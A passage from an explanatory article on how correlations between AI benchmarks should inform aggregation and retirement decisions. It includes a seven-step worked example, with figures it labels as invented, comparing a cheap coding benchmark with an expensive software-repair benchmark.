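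*Balance of Benchmarks* also ranked the same models using the full pool and a selection of ten benchmarks, then tested how well each ranking predicted the models' order on held-out benchmarks. In the stricter of two comparisons, the average Spearman correlation was 0.839 with the full pool and 0.804 with the selection. In the broader comparison, the full pool's advantage was similar at first, but it fell to 0.024 when the paper excluded 38 benchmarks with unclear test conditions, and was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is modest evidence for keeping related benchmarks. Equal weights predicted about as well as the new weights, so the main benefit of the new weights is that repeated entries disturb the ranking less.

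No such rule can determine how much coding should count relative to medicine, because that depends on what the average is for. Merging benchmarks can change a ranking considerably, as it did in the physical-AI audit.

### A reporting procedure for one pair

Suppose a company uses benchmark A, a cheap set of short programming exercises, and benchmark B, an expensive test in which agents repair real software. Rho between them is 0.92, and the company wants to know whether it still needs B. The steps below build on the recommendations of Perlitz and colleagues, and their results are invented for illustration.

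1. Name the model population. The company has tested 40 general-purpose models released since January 2025, all with the same tools. If it now wants to choose a specialised coding model, the correlation may not apply, and it should run B.

2. Count the models and families. The 40 models come from ten families of four. If models from the same family have a correlation of 0.7 on each benchmark, the 40 are worth about 16 independent models. If nearly all of them came from two families, the company should test others before making any of the three decisions.

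3. Give an interval. The 95% interval for rho is 0.84 to 0.96 with 40 independent models and 0.74 to 0.98 with 16. At 0.74, the benchmarks would order almost one pair of models in four differently. This is a reason not to retire B yet, but the decision to skip a run depends more on the prediction error in points.

4. Repeat the calculation within tiers. Rho is 0.85 among the 28 weaker models and 0.45 among the 12 strongest. The company can use A to screen out weak models, but it should run B on the finalists.

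5. Estimate reliability in each tier. Among the 12 strongest models, it is 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B. Even two tests of exactly the same ability would then have a correlation of only about 0.65, so much of the disagreement at the top may be noise. The company should repeat B or add tasks before using it to choose a finalist, and it shouldn't treat the disagreement as proof that B tests something different.

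6. Remove the effect of general capability, using an index that contains neither A nor B. If the index has correlations of 0.90 with A and 0.88 with B, the partial correlation between A and B is 0.62. This supports merging them into one programming score, provided that the tasks require similar skills. A value near zero would be a reason to keep them separate in the average, even if A predicted B well.

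7. Check the prediction on later models. The company fixes its formula for predicting B from A and then runs both benchmarks on the next ten models. The median error is 3 points, but the formula overestimates one model by 14 points because its developer trained it mainly on short exercises.

*Anchor Points* (2023) reports similar misses when using correlations from one group of models to predict how other models will answer individual test items. The correlations carried over poorly to some unusual models, and predictions were generally best when the first group included several model families. The company could therefore skip B for minor updates of models it knows well, but run it on models trained in a new way. Before retiring B, it would need prediction errors to be small for those models too, and another way to find out how they fail when they repair real software.
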